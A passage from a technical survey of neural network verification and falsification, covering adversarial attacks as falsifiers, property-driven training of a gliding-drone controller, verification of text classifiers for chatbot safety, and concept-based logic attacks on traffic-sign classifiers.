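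The last benchmark had 291 rules requiring two CIFAR-10 networks, one of them with more than 588,000 neurons, to give equivalent outputs. Neither the verifiers nor ReluDiff, a tool made for comparing networks, could run on it. PGD found the most violations, but BIM, DeepFool and TensorFuzz each found at least one that the others missed. Shriver and colleagues therefore recommend running several falsifiers in parallel and stopping at the first violation. Across all benchmarks and falsifiers, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds.

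Some of these comparisons favor the attacks, especially PGD. PGD could restart from new random points until the hour was up, while the other four attacks ran once. ERAN could not find violations because its method only tries to prove properties. The verifiers found no violations on DroNet because they did not support its residual connections, which let data skip layers. Ladner and colleagues list several verifiers in the 2026 competition that support such connections.

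The DroNet rules also apply to every possible greyscale image, including random noise. An image that violates a rule proves that the rule is false as written, but the drone's camera might never produce that image.

### Where the rewriting makes attacks harder

The number of disjuncts can grow quickly. The rule that two ten-class networks always predict the same class can fail in 90 ways, one for each ordered pair of different classes, and each becomes a disjunct with 18 comparisons. If the negated property consists of 20 two-way choices joined by "and", its disjunctive normal form has about a million disjuncts, and DNNF would have to attack a network for each one before reporting that it found no violation.

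The added ReLU units also remove information from the gradient. A unit outputs zero once its comparison holds, so the gradient doesn't indicate whether the next step will break that comparison again. In the example, y_A is 1.15 and y_B is 0.65 at (0.6, 0.55). Only the second comparison fails there, so a step of 0.2 raises x1 to its limit of 0.7 and lowers x2 to 0.35. This raises y_B to 1.05, but it also lowers y_A to 1.05, below the required 1.1. PGD can correct this in its next step, but FGSM can't because it takes only one step.

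As with DL2's loss for a negated property, the gradient is zero inside the violating region, so an attack stops at the first violation it reaches. Because the outputs are tied there, software that counts an attack as successful only when another class scores strictly higher can also miss the violation. For TensorFuzz, Shriver and colleagues supplied a test that accepts ties.

The opposite problem can occur when the input is far from a violation. Suppose DroNet's angle is +15 degrees and the attack is searching for an angle below −5. Output 0 is then at least 20, large enough for the cross-entropy gradient to round to zero, as in the first section's example with scores multiplied by 1,000. Dividing output 0 by a constant would solve this.

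It would not solve a related problem, which is that output 0 adds degrees to probabilities. Bringing the angle one degree closer to a violation therefore outweighs any possible rise in the collision probability, so the search can move towards images where that probability is high and the rule does not apply.

The added layers cannot test strict inequalities directly. They can test whether y_B is at least 0.8, but an input with y_B exactly 0.8 obeys the rule, so DNNF replaces 0.8 with the next larger number that the computer can represent. Real numbers have no next number, so the proof of equivalence applies only to computer arithmetic. The shift is so small that rounding elsewhere in the network can cancel it. Ladner and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the 2026 competition, where an input very close to the boundary could count as a counterexample in one program but not in another.

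### Attacking a learned model of a physical system

DNNF needs a neural network, but many safety rules concern machines that have no network in them. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied it to such systems, in which software controls a physical process, by first training a network to imitate them. Their method has four steps:

1. Simulate the system many times from random starting states and with random control inputs.
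2. Train a network to predict the system's state from the starting state, the control inputs and the elapsed time.
3. Use DNNF to search for an input that takes the predicted state into an unsafe region.
4. Simulate the real system on that input. If it stays safe, the counterexample is spurious, so exclude that input and search again.

Kundu and colleagues tested 37 safety rules for systems such as an automatic transmission, a fighter jet and a line of cars, allowing an hour for each attempt. They also searched the trained networks with verifiers, and tried a decision tree in place of a network. The tree learns which ranges of inputs bring the system close to a violation, and the method runs random simulations within those ranges. The table gives the average time, in seconds, of the successful runs out of ten.

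| Rule | PGD through DNNF | NNENUM (verifier) | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two water tanks, TT2 | 997 | 4 | 2 |
| Oscillator, Osc1 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Navigation, NAV1 | 1,096 (5 runs succeeded) | timed out | 148 |
| Transmission, AT1 | 73 (1 run succeeded) | 143 (1 run succeeded) | timed out |

PGD was the fastest of the four attacks tested. It found counterexamples for 14 rules. NNENUM found them for 11 of those 14, and was faster than PGD on six. The decision tree succeeded on 33 rules. Part of its lead comes from 13 rules about the order or duration of events, which the network method does not support. On the other 24 rules, the tree still succeeded on 23, compared with 14 for PGD.

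The networks' times also exclude training, which took between 0.1 and 4.3 hours per system, while the tree's times include its training. A network can be reused for new rules about the same system, so training time matters less when there are many rules to test. Kundu and colleagues also chose the networks' sizes by how often the networks led to counterexamples on a fixed set of test rules, so the results may look better than they would on new rules.

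The tree's task is easier because it only has to identify a promising region, where simulations of the real system then look for a violation. The network has to predict the state accurately enough for a single point to be a real violation. After one spurious point is removed, the attack can still return a point right beside it. Each removal also lengthens the formula, because an input that differs from the removed point must lie above or below it in at least one of n dimensions, which adds 2n alternatives.

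### Merging the subproblems into one network

Ladner and colleagues describe Agate, a new tool by David Shriver that took part in the 2026 competition. It uses a similar rewriting but combines all the disjuncts into a single network, so it needs one search instead of DNNF's many. A simple way to do this is to take the minimum of the disjuncts' sums, which is zero exactly when at least one disjunct holds. In the small example, the sums at the centre are 0.6 for the impossible disjunct and 0.4 for the other, so an attack would follow the second and find the counterexample. But an attack on a minimum always follows the disjunct with the smallest current sum, and it can get stuck if that disjunct has no solution. DNNF avoids this problem because it attacks each disjunct separately.

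Agate runs a simple attack in parallel with a verifier, so it can also prove properties. The verifier computes interval bounds and splits the input region into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose. The unfinished competition version did not accept strict inequalities, and a late bug in the code that processes counterexamples made it return invalid counterexamples. Shriver has since fixed the bug.

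## A gliding drone controller trained on logical rules

In 2025 Flinkow and colleagues built a framework that derives an attack from a property and trains the network on what the attack finds. The property's precondition defines the attack's search region, and the postcondition defines its objective. Their main test case was a controller for a small gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. Such drones could carry sensors for monitoring weather or pollution.

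The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass. Its task, in a two-dimensional simulation, is to glide down the line y = −x. The controller receives six inputs:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| v_x, velocity along the drone's own x-axis | 0.97 to 3.49 m/s |
| v_y, velocity along the drone's own y-axis | −0.61 to −0.04 m/s |
| ω, rate of change of the pitch angle | −0.36 to 0.05 rad/s |
| θ, pitch angle | −0.97 to −0.07 rad |
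| x, horizontal position | 0.48 to 41.71 m |
| y, vertical position | −41.68 to 4.20 m |

The controller network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU units. Its single output is the position of the centre of mass, which ranges from 0.181 to 0.193. Values above the midpoint, 0.187, pitch the drone down, and values below it pitch the drone up.

The training data come from a PID controller, a conventional controller that computes a correction from the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, which introduced the case, recorded this controller's output 24 times in each of nine simulated flights. The network learns to reproduce these outputs. It therefore predicts a number instead of a class, so the margin used in attacks on classifiers does not apply.

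### The four rules

Each rule refers to a recorded data point u₀, whose horizontal position is x₀. The rule must hold for every input u that meets its precondition.

| Rule | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Far above the line, pitch down | y ≥ 2 − x₀ | f(u) ≥ 0.187 |
| 2. Close to the line at a suitable angle, stay near the middle | −2 − x₀ ≤ y ≤ 2 − x₀ and −0.786 ≤ θ ≤ −0.747 | 0.184 ≤ f(u) ≤ 0.19 |
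| 3. Just above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, pitch up | −x₀ ≤ y ≤ 2 − x₀, ω ≤ −0.12 and v_y ≤ −0.3 | f(u) ≤ 0.187 |
| 4. Close to the line, respond smoothly (Lipschitz rule) | −2 − x₀ ≤ y ≤ 2 − x₀ | \|f(u) − f(u₀)\| ≤ 0.3 · ‖u − u₀‖₂ |

In the 2025 paper, the "moving fast" condition in rule 3 is on v_x instead of v_y, which the original case study uses. This must be a slip. Because v_x is never below 0.97, no allowed input would meet the condition and every network would satisfy the rule, yet the ordinary network in the experiment broke it on every test.

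How strict rule 4 is with L = 0.3 depends on the units. If the output stays between 0.181 and 0.193, two outputs differ by at most 0.012, so in the units of the first table, only inputs within 0.012 / 0.3 = 0.04 of the data point could break the rule. Rescaling the inputs to a common range before training, as the case study recommends for attacks, would change how strict the rule is.

### From a precondition to a box

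The framework starts with default bounds for every input, usually its lowest and highest values in the data. A condition such as l ≤ θ ≤ u replaces only the bounds for θ. Joining two conditions with "and" intersects their regions, which gives another hyper-rectangle. For a data point with x₀ = 10, rule 2 gives a hyper-rectangle in which y runs from −12 to −8, θ runs from −0.786 to −0.747, and the other four inputs keep their default bounds.

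The formal definition also covers "or" and "not", through unions and complements of regions. The resulting regions are usually not boxes. For example, "x ≤ 10 or x ≥ 30" gives two boxes with a gap between them. The software stores only one lower and one upper bound per input, so Flinkow and colleagues restrict preconditions to constant bounds. An engineer can still handle an "or" by splitting the rule in two, because a rule with the precondition "A or B" holds exactly when it holds for A and for B.

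Even simple bounds are easy to get wrong. The 2025 paper uses Property 2 of ACAS Xu as an example and correctly states that the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, but then lists the 60 as a lower bound. An attack using those bounds would search among fast intruders instead of slow ones.

A differentiable logic chosen by the user turns the postcondition into a loss. Users write the postcondition with general operations such as "at most", "and" and "or", so they can change the logic without rewriting the postcondition. The choices include DL2, several fuzzy logics and Signal Temporal Logic, which engineers originally developed to describe signals over time, according to the public software package's PyPI page, *Property-Driven Machine Learning*.

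### The combined objective

The framework minimises the following over the network's weights θ_N:

average over training pairs (u₀, t) of [ λ · L(f(u₀), t) + (1 − λ) · max L_Q(u₀, u) ], where the maximum runs over all u in the box.

Here t is the recorded output, L the ordinary prediction loss, L_Q the loss for violating the postcondition and λ a weight between 0 and 1. L uses the original input, and only L_Q uses the attacked one, whereas the adversarial training described in the first section trains the network on the attacked input with the original label.

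Training uses the same loop as DL2, except that PGD raises L_Q instead of lowering the loss of the negated rule. PGD starts at random points in each box and clips every input to its own bounds after each step.

### Balancing the two losses with GradNorm

The two losses can differ greatly in size. A DL2 loss for rule 1 is at most a few thousandths, because the output varies so little, while a fuzzy loss can approach 1. With a badly chosen λ, either the rule or the data would have almost no effect on training.

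Flinkow and colleagues avoid choosing λ by hand. They use a method that Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, developed for networks that learn several tasks at once. GradNorm gives each loss its own weight and adjusts the weights during training:

1. For each loss, multiply by the current weight and measure the length of the gradient with respect to some of the network's shared weights, usually the last shared layer.
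2. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training. A high ratio means that this loss has fallen slowly.
3. Divide each ratio by the average ratio, which gives a relative rate r.
4. Set a target length for each gradient: the average length times r^α, where α controls how strongly the method helps the slower loss.
5. Move the weights so that the actual lengths approach their targets, then rescale the weights so that their sum stays constant.

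Suppose the prediction loss's gradient has length 4 and the rule loss's gradient has length 0.5, for an average of 2.25. The prediction loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the rule loss to 60%, so their relative rates are 0.5 and 1.5. The example code in *A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch* (Flinkow, 2025) uses α = 1.5, which gives target gradient lengths of about 0.8 and 4.1. GradNorm therefore lowers the weight of the prediction loss and raises the weight of the rule loss.

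Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on two artificial tasks that were alike except that the outputs of one were 100 times larger. With equal weights, the task with larger outputs prevented the network from learning the other. GradNorm raised the weight of the task with smaller outputs, and overall performance improved.

Unlike the losses in those experiments, a logical loss can be exactly zero. When the attack finds no violation in a batch, the rule's gradient is zero whatever its weight. If the loss is zero at the start of training, the ratio in step 2 is undefined unless the software substitutes another value. GradNorm also balances learning speeds without accounting for whether a rule matters more than accuracy. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues' experiments used a simpler scheme that sets the rule's weight in proportion to the ratio of the two gradient lengths.

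### Choosing the step size

A box with unequal sides makes PGD's step size harder to choose. In rule 2, the pitch angle has a range of 0.039 radians, while the horizontal position has a range of about 41 metres. A step of 0.1 in every input would be larger than the whole range of angles but only about 1/400 of the range of positions. Rescaling all inputs to run from 0 to 1 helps, but the allowed angles would still fill only about 4% of their scale.

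The framework therefore uses a version of AutoPGD adapted to boxes. AutoPGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. Croce and Hein also gave it momentum, so each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. It first checks progress after 22% of its iterations, which is 11 of the 50 used in the drone experiments. Each attack in those experiments had 80 random restarts.

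### Results

The baseline network learned only from the recorded data, while each of the other networks also learned from one rule. The prediction error is the root mean squared error, in the units of the output. The figures for rule 3 also appear in Flinkow's slides.

| Rule | Training | Prediction error | Constraint accuracy (%) | Constraint security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 0.00036 | 96.88 | 34.38 |
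| 1 | DL2 | 0.00066 | 100.00 | 98.44 |
| 1 | Fuzzy logic | 0.00069 | 100.00 | 98.44 |
| 3 | Baseline | 0.00036 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | DL2 | 0.00123 | 100.00 | 95.31 |
| 3 | Fuzzy logic | 0.00116 | 100.00 | 92.19 |

On rule 2, the baseline had a constraint accuracy of 23.44% and a constraint security of 0%. Training with DL2 raised constraint security to 95.31% but roughly tripled the prediction error. On the Lipschitz rule, DL2 reached a constraint security of 71.88%, and fuzzy logic reached 93.75%.

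All these percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test set of 64 points, each worth about 1.6 percentage points. If so, DL2 and fuzzy logic differ by two test points on rule 3 and by 14 on the Lipschitz rule. The Lipschitz rule is a single comparison, so the logics' treatment of "and" and "or" cannot explain the difference there. But the logics also score comparisons differently, since DL2 uses the absolute size of a violation, while the fuzzy logic in the team's earlier library uses its relative size.

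Random testing can miss many violations. For the baseline network, random inputs revealed a violation of rule 1 at 2 of the 64 points, while the attack found one at 42. The baseline broke rule 3 on every random input, so the two methods did not differ there. The case study describes rule 3 as desirable behaviour that does not occur in the data, so a network that only imitates the PID controller has no examples to learn it from.

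The loss of accuracy is moderate in absolute terms. The error is about 3% of the output's range for the baseline and about 10% for the DL2 network trained on rule 3. But these figures don't measure how well the drone flies, because small errors can accumulate over a flight, and a network that departs from the PID controller may occasionally steer better. Testing how well the trained networks fly would require running them in the simulator.

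Training a separate network for each rule also does not show whether one controller can learn all four. A deployed drone would need a single network that satisfies them together.

The team used the same method in the MNIST experiment described earlier, in which DL2 raised constraint security from 0.49% to 92.38%. In the code on Flinkow's slides, the outputs are probabilities, so the limit δ = 0.05 means no class's probability may change by more than five percentage points.

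These MNIST figures are slightly optimistic because the team selected and evaluated the network on the same test images, which favours lucky results. It reported whichever of the last ten passes through the training data had the highest product of accuracy, constraint accuracy and constraint security on those images.

### Rules that link two inputs

"Above the line" means that y is greater than −x. This condition links two inputs, so the region it describes has a sloping edge, which a box cannot have. The original case study states the rules in this form. Flinkow and colleagues replaced the drone's x-position with the data point's, x₀, which turns the sloping edge into a constant bound on y.

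The replacement changes rule 1, which as printed limits y but not x. For a data point with x₀ = 30, the box contains every allowed input with y ≥ −28. One of these inputs has x = 5 and y = −20. At x = 5 the line is at y = −5, so this drone is 15 metres below the line, and rule 1 requires it to pitch down further.

The boxes can also make the rules conflict. For x₀ = 20, the box for rule 3 covers heights from −20 to −18 and requires an output of at most 0.187. For x₀ = 30, the box for rule 1 covers the same heights and requires an output of at least 0.187. To satisfy both, a network would have to output exactly 0.187 wherever the boxes overlap.

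Fixing x at x₀ would remove both problems, but the attack would then check only the horizontal positions that occur in the data. The attack could instead search over x and h = x + y, the height above the line. "Far above the line" would then become the bound h ≥ 2, but the limits on y would become a joint constraint on x and h. DNNF's rewriting could in principle express the original condition directly, with an extra ReLU unit. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that boxes are imprecise here, and mention convex hulls as a more accurate alternative that takes more computation.

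### How much the attack may have missed

These experiments measure constraint security with PGD, the same kind of attack that generated the training inputs. A network can learn to resist that attack but still violate the constraint on inputs that another search would find.

The losses add to this risk because, as Flinkow and colleagues noted in 2026, DL2 and fuzzy losses have no gradient once a property holds. If the evaluation followed such a loss, a run that started at an input satisfying the property would stay there, and 80 restarts would only test 80 random inputs. If violations fill 1% of a box, 80 random inputs miss all of them 45% of the time.

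Even the baseline's large gap on rule 1 does not show that gradients helped. Random inputs broke the rule about 3% of the time. If violations were spread evenly over the boxes, 80 random inputs per box would include a violation in about 92% of boxes, more than the 66% in which the attack succeeded.

The original case study tried to prove the rules with the verifier Marabou, which accepts conditions that link inputs. The study used smaller networks, with hidden layers of at most six units, so its results do not directly apply to larger ones. For rule 1, the study looked for the smallest distance above the line from which Marabou could prove that the network always pitches the drone down. Training had used a distance of 2 metres, but Marabou could prove the rule only from 30 metres for the DL2 network and 27 metres for the Gödel network. The study calls these distances too large to be useful.

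For the ordinary network, the distance was 46 metres. But under the ranges in the first table, a drone can be at most 41.71 + 4.20 = 45.91 metres above the line. No allowed input meets the precondition at 46 metres, so the proof establishes nothing about the network. The same applies to a mirror-image rule for drones below the line. Every network passed that rule only from 42 metres, but a drone can be at most 41.20 metres below the line.

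The attack and verification results also differed widely on MNIST. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025) trained networks for standard robustness at ε = 0.4. The attack found no counterexample for the DL2 network on any test image, but a verifier proved the property at the same ε for 73 of the 356 images in its reported total (20.5%).

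## Text classifiers: building the attack region from rewritten sentences

Every input of the drone controller is a physical quantity, so an engineer can choose sensible bounds for it. The input of a text classifier is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from a sentence. The individual numbers have no meaning that would suggest bounds. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues therefore derived the bounds from examples in *NLP Verification* (2024). They rewrote each sentence in several ways, embedded all the versions, and used the smallest hyper-rectangle containing the embeddings as the precondition.

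They chose two tasks in which a missed question could cause harm. The first is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose. The R-U-A-Robot dataset for this task has 6,800 sentences, half of them positive. These include 680 ambiguous questions, which the team counted as positive because they preferred false alarms to missed questions. The second task is to recognise medical queries, so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. Its dataset has 1,417 medical and 1,500 non-medical queries.

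The classifier would sit in front of a chatbot and send such questions to a fixed, rule-based reply. It is small, with 30 inputs, 128 ReLU units and two outputs. The properties cover only the classifier because encoders have tens of millions of parameters or more, too many for the verifiers.

### Why an ε-ball is a poor region for text

Almost any point near a photograph is another image that a screen could display, but sentences are discrete. No sentence lies halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a person?". The encoder maps each sentence to one point, and most points in the space correspond to no sentence. A ball around a sentence's embedding may therefore contain no other sentence. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) argue in *ANTONIO* that a proof about such a ball gives no more assurance than measuring the network's accuracy.

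The 2024 experiments confirmed this problem. The team generated 11,209 rewritten medical queries and counted how many fell inside the ε-cubes around the original ones. With ε = 0.005, the incomplete verifier ERAN proved the property for 97.9% of the cubes, but the cubes contained only 10 of the rewrites in total. With ε = 0.05, the cubes contained 28.5% of the rewrites, but ERAN proved the property for only 5% of the cubes.

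### From a sentence to a hyper-rectangle

ANTONIO, the team's Python library, builds and uses the regions in six steps:

1. **Rewrite the sentence.** At the character level, ANTONIO inserts, deletes, repeats, swaps or mistypes a letter, as in "Are you a ronot?". At the word level, it deletes, repeats or reorders words, changes verb forms or adds a negation. At the sentence level, a language model such as Polyjuice or Vicuna rephrases the whole sentence.
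2. **Embed all the versions.** The encoder, Sentence-BERT, returns 384 numbers per sentence. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, reduces these to 30 while keeping as much of the variation as possible.
3. **Rotate the data.** The rotation lines up the directions of greatest variation with the axes, so that boxes fit the data more closely.
4. **Draw the box.** For each of the 30 coordinates, the bounds are the lowest and highest values among the original sentence and its rewrites.
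5. **Train the classifier.** PGD searches each box for the most damaging point, with a separate step size for each coordinate, and training teaches the network to classify that point correctly.
6. **Verify the result.** ANTONIO exports the network to ONNX and the properties to VNN-LIB, so that any compatible verifier can check them.

In two dimensions, a sentence at (0.40, 0.60) with rewrites at (0.44, 0.52) and (0.35, 0.61) would give a box spanning 0.35 to 0.44 on the first axis and 0.52 to 0.61 on the second. The postcondition requires the positive class to have the higher score everywhere in the box.

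A convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the points, would fit more tightly than a box. Casadio and colleagues rejected it because the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a single sentence with a few rewrites, the hull is easy to describe, and the main problem is that it would almost never contain a new sentence. Seven points in 30 dimensions, for example, span at most six dimensions. The extra space in a box leaves room for new sentences, although it also includes points that correspond to no sentence.

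A single box around all positive sentences would be much too large. The team had to shrink it to exclude negative sentences, and ERAN still could not prove the property.

### Cubes compared with boxes around rewrites

The table compares cubes of ε = 0.05 with boxes around rewrites. The boxes use word-level rewrites for the robot questions and Polyjuice rewrites for the medical queries. All figures are percentages. The last two columns show verified satisfaction, measured with the complete verifier Marabou, for an ordinarily trained network and one trained with PGD in the same kind of region.

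| Region | New rewrites inside | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, cubes | 38.5 | 1.8 | 18.5 |
| Robot questions, boxes | 47.7 | 11.7 | 45.1 |
| Medical queries, cubes | 28.5 | 38.0 | 62.6 |
| Medical queries, boxes | 28.7 | 61.6 | 82.2 |

For the robot questions, the boxes did better on every measure, although their average volume is only 28% larger than that of the cubes. Their shape must therefore account for much of the improvement. For the medical queries, the boxes contained just 28 more rewrites than the cubes, out of 11,209. Their advantage is that the verifier could prove the property for many more of them, even though their average volume is about 200 times larger. (In 30 dimensions, sides about a fifth longer are enough to produce that difference.)

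The first column probably overstates how well the boxes cover new rewrites, because these came from the same original sentences, and partly from the same rules, as the rewrites that defined the boxes. "Are you a robot?" has only four words to delete, for example, so some new versions probably repeat old ones, which the box was built to contain. The column also counts rewrites in every region, whether or not Marabou could prove the property there.

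A later experiment in the same paper counted only rewrites in proved regions. It combined character-level, word-level and Vicuna rewrites, and after PGD training the proved regions contained 70.1% of the medical rewrites. But the number of rewrites tested, 15,530, matches the number generated to build the regions, so these were apparently the same sentences. That would explain why the result is so close to the share of regions proved, 70.6%. The result therefore provides little evidence about how many unseen sentences the proved regions would contain.

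### What training inside the regions achieved

PGD training in the boxes greatly increased verified satisfaction and lowered test accuracy by only about one percentage point. Adding the rewrites to the training data without an attack did not have this effect, and for the medical boxes it reduced verified satisfaction from 61.6% to 38.2%. A network can classify every rewrite correctly and still fail at points between them.

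Casadio and colleagues conclude that the knowledge of sentence meaning encoded in the boxes played the key role in training. The evidence is mixed. A network trained in plain ε-cubes reached 41.9% on the robot boxes, close to the 45.1% of the network trained in the boxes. On the medical boxes, box training scored higher with Marabou (82.2% to 66.2%), but cube training scored higher with ERAN (59.8% to 57.4%). Much of the benefit may come from attacking a region of roughly the right size.

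The experiment with mixed rewrites also tested the networks on real sentences. An ordinary network recognised 91.3% of the robot questions in the test set, but only 71.9% of their rewrites. After PGD training in the boxes, it recognised 98.6% of the questions and 94.7% of the rewrites. Because the rewrites were random, this is evidence of robustness to ordinary variation in wording, not to a determined attacker.

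The training also increased false alarms. On the original test sentences, the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. With the largest encoder tested, the same training reduced this share to 60.2%. Every property in these experiments requires a positive answer, so a network that classified every sentence as positive would satisfy them all. Reports of verified satisfaction therefore need to include a measure of false alarms, just as reports of image classifiers' robustness need to include accuracy.

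### The safeNLP benchmark

The team turned this pipeline into safeNLP, which joined the yearly verification competition in 2024 as its first text benchmark. The benchmark has one PGD-trained network for each task and 1,080 randomly chosen boxes, with a time limit of 20 seconds per box. Each specification contains only 60 bounds, two per input, and one comparison between the scores.

Ladner and colleagues report 2026 results in which two verifiers settled every case, proving the property for 418 boxes and finding counterexamples in the other 662. So 61% of the boxes contained a violation, even though the networks had been trained against attacks in boxes of this kind. Because no case was left undecided, time limits cannot explain the low verified satisfaction here.

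These violations were difficult to find without gradients. SobolBox, the sampling program described earlier, found counterexamples in 203 of the 662 boxes. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs instead of 30, it found 42 of the 47 violations.

### The embedding gap

A counterexample in safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers, and nobody knows how to turn such a list back into a sentence. The 662 counterexamples prove that 662 properties are false, but they do not show that the classifier would miss 662 questions, because some or all of the lists may not correspond to any sentence.

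Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions of numbers and the sentences they should represent the "embedding gap". Cordeiro and colleagues described it in 2025 as a general problem in verifying programs that contain neural networks. Their example is an input that can only be "yes" or "no", which a program encodes as 0 or 1. Specifications usually allow every value from 0 to 1, so a verifier may return a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no". Writing "x = 0 or x = 1" would be exact, but verification requires more computation with each added "or". For text, an exact specification would have to list the embedding of every allowed sentence. If that list were short enough to write down, the network could simply be run on each entry, and no verifier would be needed.

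The gap also affects proofs, because a region where the network is proved robust may contain sentences with a different meaning. For example, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chat partner is human. If this rewrite is used to define the box, a proof that the network gives the whole box the original question's label guarantees that it misclassifies the rewrite.

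To measure this problem, the team counted the proved regions that contained a negative sentence or one of its rewrites. They found none for the medical queries and at most three for the robot questions. One of the sentences was "You a chump", a rewrite of "Are you a chump?". The paper reports a highest rate of 0.09%, which is three out of all 3,400 regions. Only about 740 of those were proved, so the rate among proved regions was about 0.4%.

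The corrected rate still leaves out sentences like Vicuna's, because a rewrite of a positive sentence counts as positive whatever it means. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewrites of robot questions. One judged the positive label wrong for 20% and the other for 24%, although they often disagreed about individual sentences. Errors in the rewrites may therefore be a larger problem than negative sentences that fall inside a region.

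The team tried to remove bad rewrites by keeping only those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the original's. For the robot questions, this raised verified satisfaction after training from 15.9% to 21.9%. The filter removes distant points, which makes the boxes smaller and easier to verify. But it relies on the same encoder that creates the gap, so it cannot detect a change of meaning that the encoder has missed. In one pair, the original question was whether having feelings would make "you" a computer or a human, while the rewrite referred to "it" instead. Both human judges considered the meanings similar but the label wrong, since only the original is about the chatbot.

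### Attacks that swap words directly

Other attacks on text change the sentence itself. Some identify the words that most affect the prediction, then misspell them or replace them with synonyms. Each result is a real sentence that passes through both the encoder and the classifier, so a successful attack shows a failure of the whole system. A counterexample in a box concerns only the classifier.

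Word swaps can still change a sentence's meaning. Casadio and colleagues note that even replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. The number of combinations also grows quickly with sentence length. A ten-word sentence with five substitutes for each word has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million, and an attack usually tries only a small fraction of them.

Casadio and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Robin Jia and colleagues that covers all these versions at once. It computes bounds over the embeddings of each word's permitted substitutes, then trains the network to keep its prediction throughout those bounds. A smaller embedding gap remains, because the bounds also include points between words. A proof still covers every permitted substitution, but it may fail because of a point that no combination of words can produce.

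Casadio and colleagues did not run a word-swapping attack on their own networks, so their results do not show which kind of attack finds more failures. An attacker could combine the two by using PGD to find a counterexample in the box, generating many rewrites of the sentence, and testing those whose embeddings lie closest to the counterexample. Any rewrite that the classifier got wrong would be a real sentence, so a person could check whether its meaning had changed.

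## Traffic signs: attacking a rule about concepts instead of a class label

Anyone who knows road signs can write the rule "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposed an attack on rules of this kind. An ordinary attack on a photograph of a stop sign succeeds once the network no longer predicts "stop sign". The proposed attack succeeds only if the network also continues to detect red and an octagon, so that its outputs break the rule.

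Their position paper defines the attack, proves two theorems and sets out hypotheses, but reports no experiments. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) reported the first experiments a year later in *Attack logics, not outputs*, a longer paper with the same main title.

### Adding concept outputs to a trained network

A traffic-sign classifier has an output for "stop sign" but none for "red" or "octagonal". Dankworth and Schwalbe add the missing outputs with small linear classifiers, one per concept. To build the one for "octagonal", an engineer collects images with and without octagons, runs the trained network on them and records the values v of one hidden layer. Training then finds weights w and a constant b for which

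octagonal(x) = σ(w · v(x) + b)

is close to 1 on images with an octagon and close to 0 on the others. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers call w a concept activation vector, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used such vectors to explain networks' predictions.

*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) had already combined concept classifiers with written rules to monitor pedestrian detectors. If a concept classifier found an arm where the detector reported no person, the monitor raised an alarm. An attack needs more reliable classifiers than a monitor does, because it steers inputs towards the classifiers' mistakes, which a monitor encounters only by chance.

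With the new outputs, the robustness property has the usual form: for every image x within ε of the photograph, if red(x) and octagonal(x), then stop_sign(x). The distance limit is the precondition, and the whole if-then rule is the postcondition.

### From the rule to a gradient

Since all three outputs lie between 0 and 1, a fuzzy logic can give the rule a truth value. Suppose the network gives red 0.9, octagonal 0.8 and stop sign 0.3. Reading "if A then B" as "not A or B", the two most common logics give:

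- **Product logic:** "red and octagonal" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the rule is 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.496.
- **Min/max (Gödel) logic:** "red and octagonal" is min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8, and the rule is max(1 − 0.8, 0.3) = 0.3.

The goal of the attack is to push this truth value towards 0. Any gradient attack can do this, because the formulas and the concept classifiers are differentiable almost everywhere. For PGD, the only change is to replace the usual loss with the negated truth value. The table shows how fast the truth value changes with each output.

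| Logic | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | −0.56 | −0.63 | 0.72 |
| Min/max | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under product logic, all three outputs receive a gradient, so the attack lowers the stop-sign output and raises both concepts. Under min/max logic, the attack at first lowers only the stop-sign output. Once that falls below 0.2, the gradient switches to "octagonal", which then determines the truth value.

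On a clear stop sign, both versions start out much like an ordinary attack and do little to keep the concepts in place until the stop-sign output has fallen. For example, if the stop-sign output is 0.95 and the concepts are as before, the product gradients are 0.72 for the stop sign and about −0.04 for each concept.

Another kind of fuzzy implication makes a rule completely true whenever its conclusion is at least as true as its condition. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) shows that the gradient of this implication vanishes on at least half of all possible pairs of truth values. It vanishes for the clear stop sign, since 0.95 exceeds 0.72, so an attack using this implication could not start there.

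The attacker also has to decide when the rule counts as broken. If each output counts as yes above 0.5 and no below it, then the min/max truth value is below 0.5 exactly when the rule is broken, apart from ties. With product logic, the same threshold can miss violations. For example, if red and octagonal are both 0.7 and stop sign is 0.3, the rule is broken, but its truth value is 0.657.

### The two theorems

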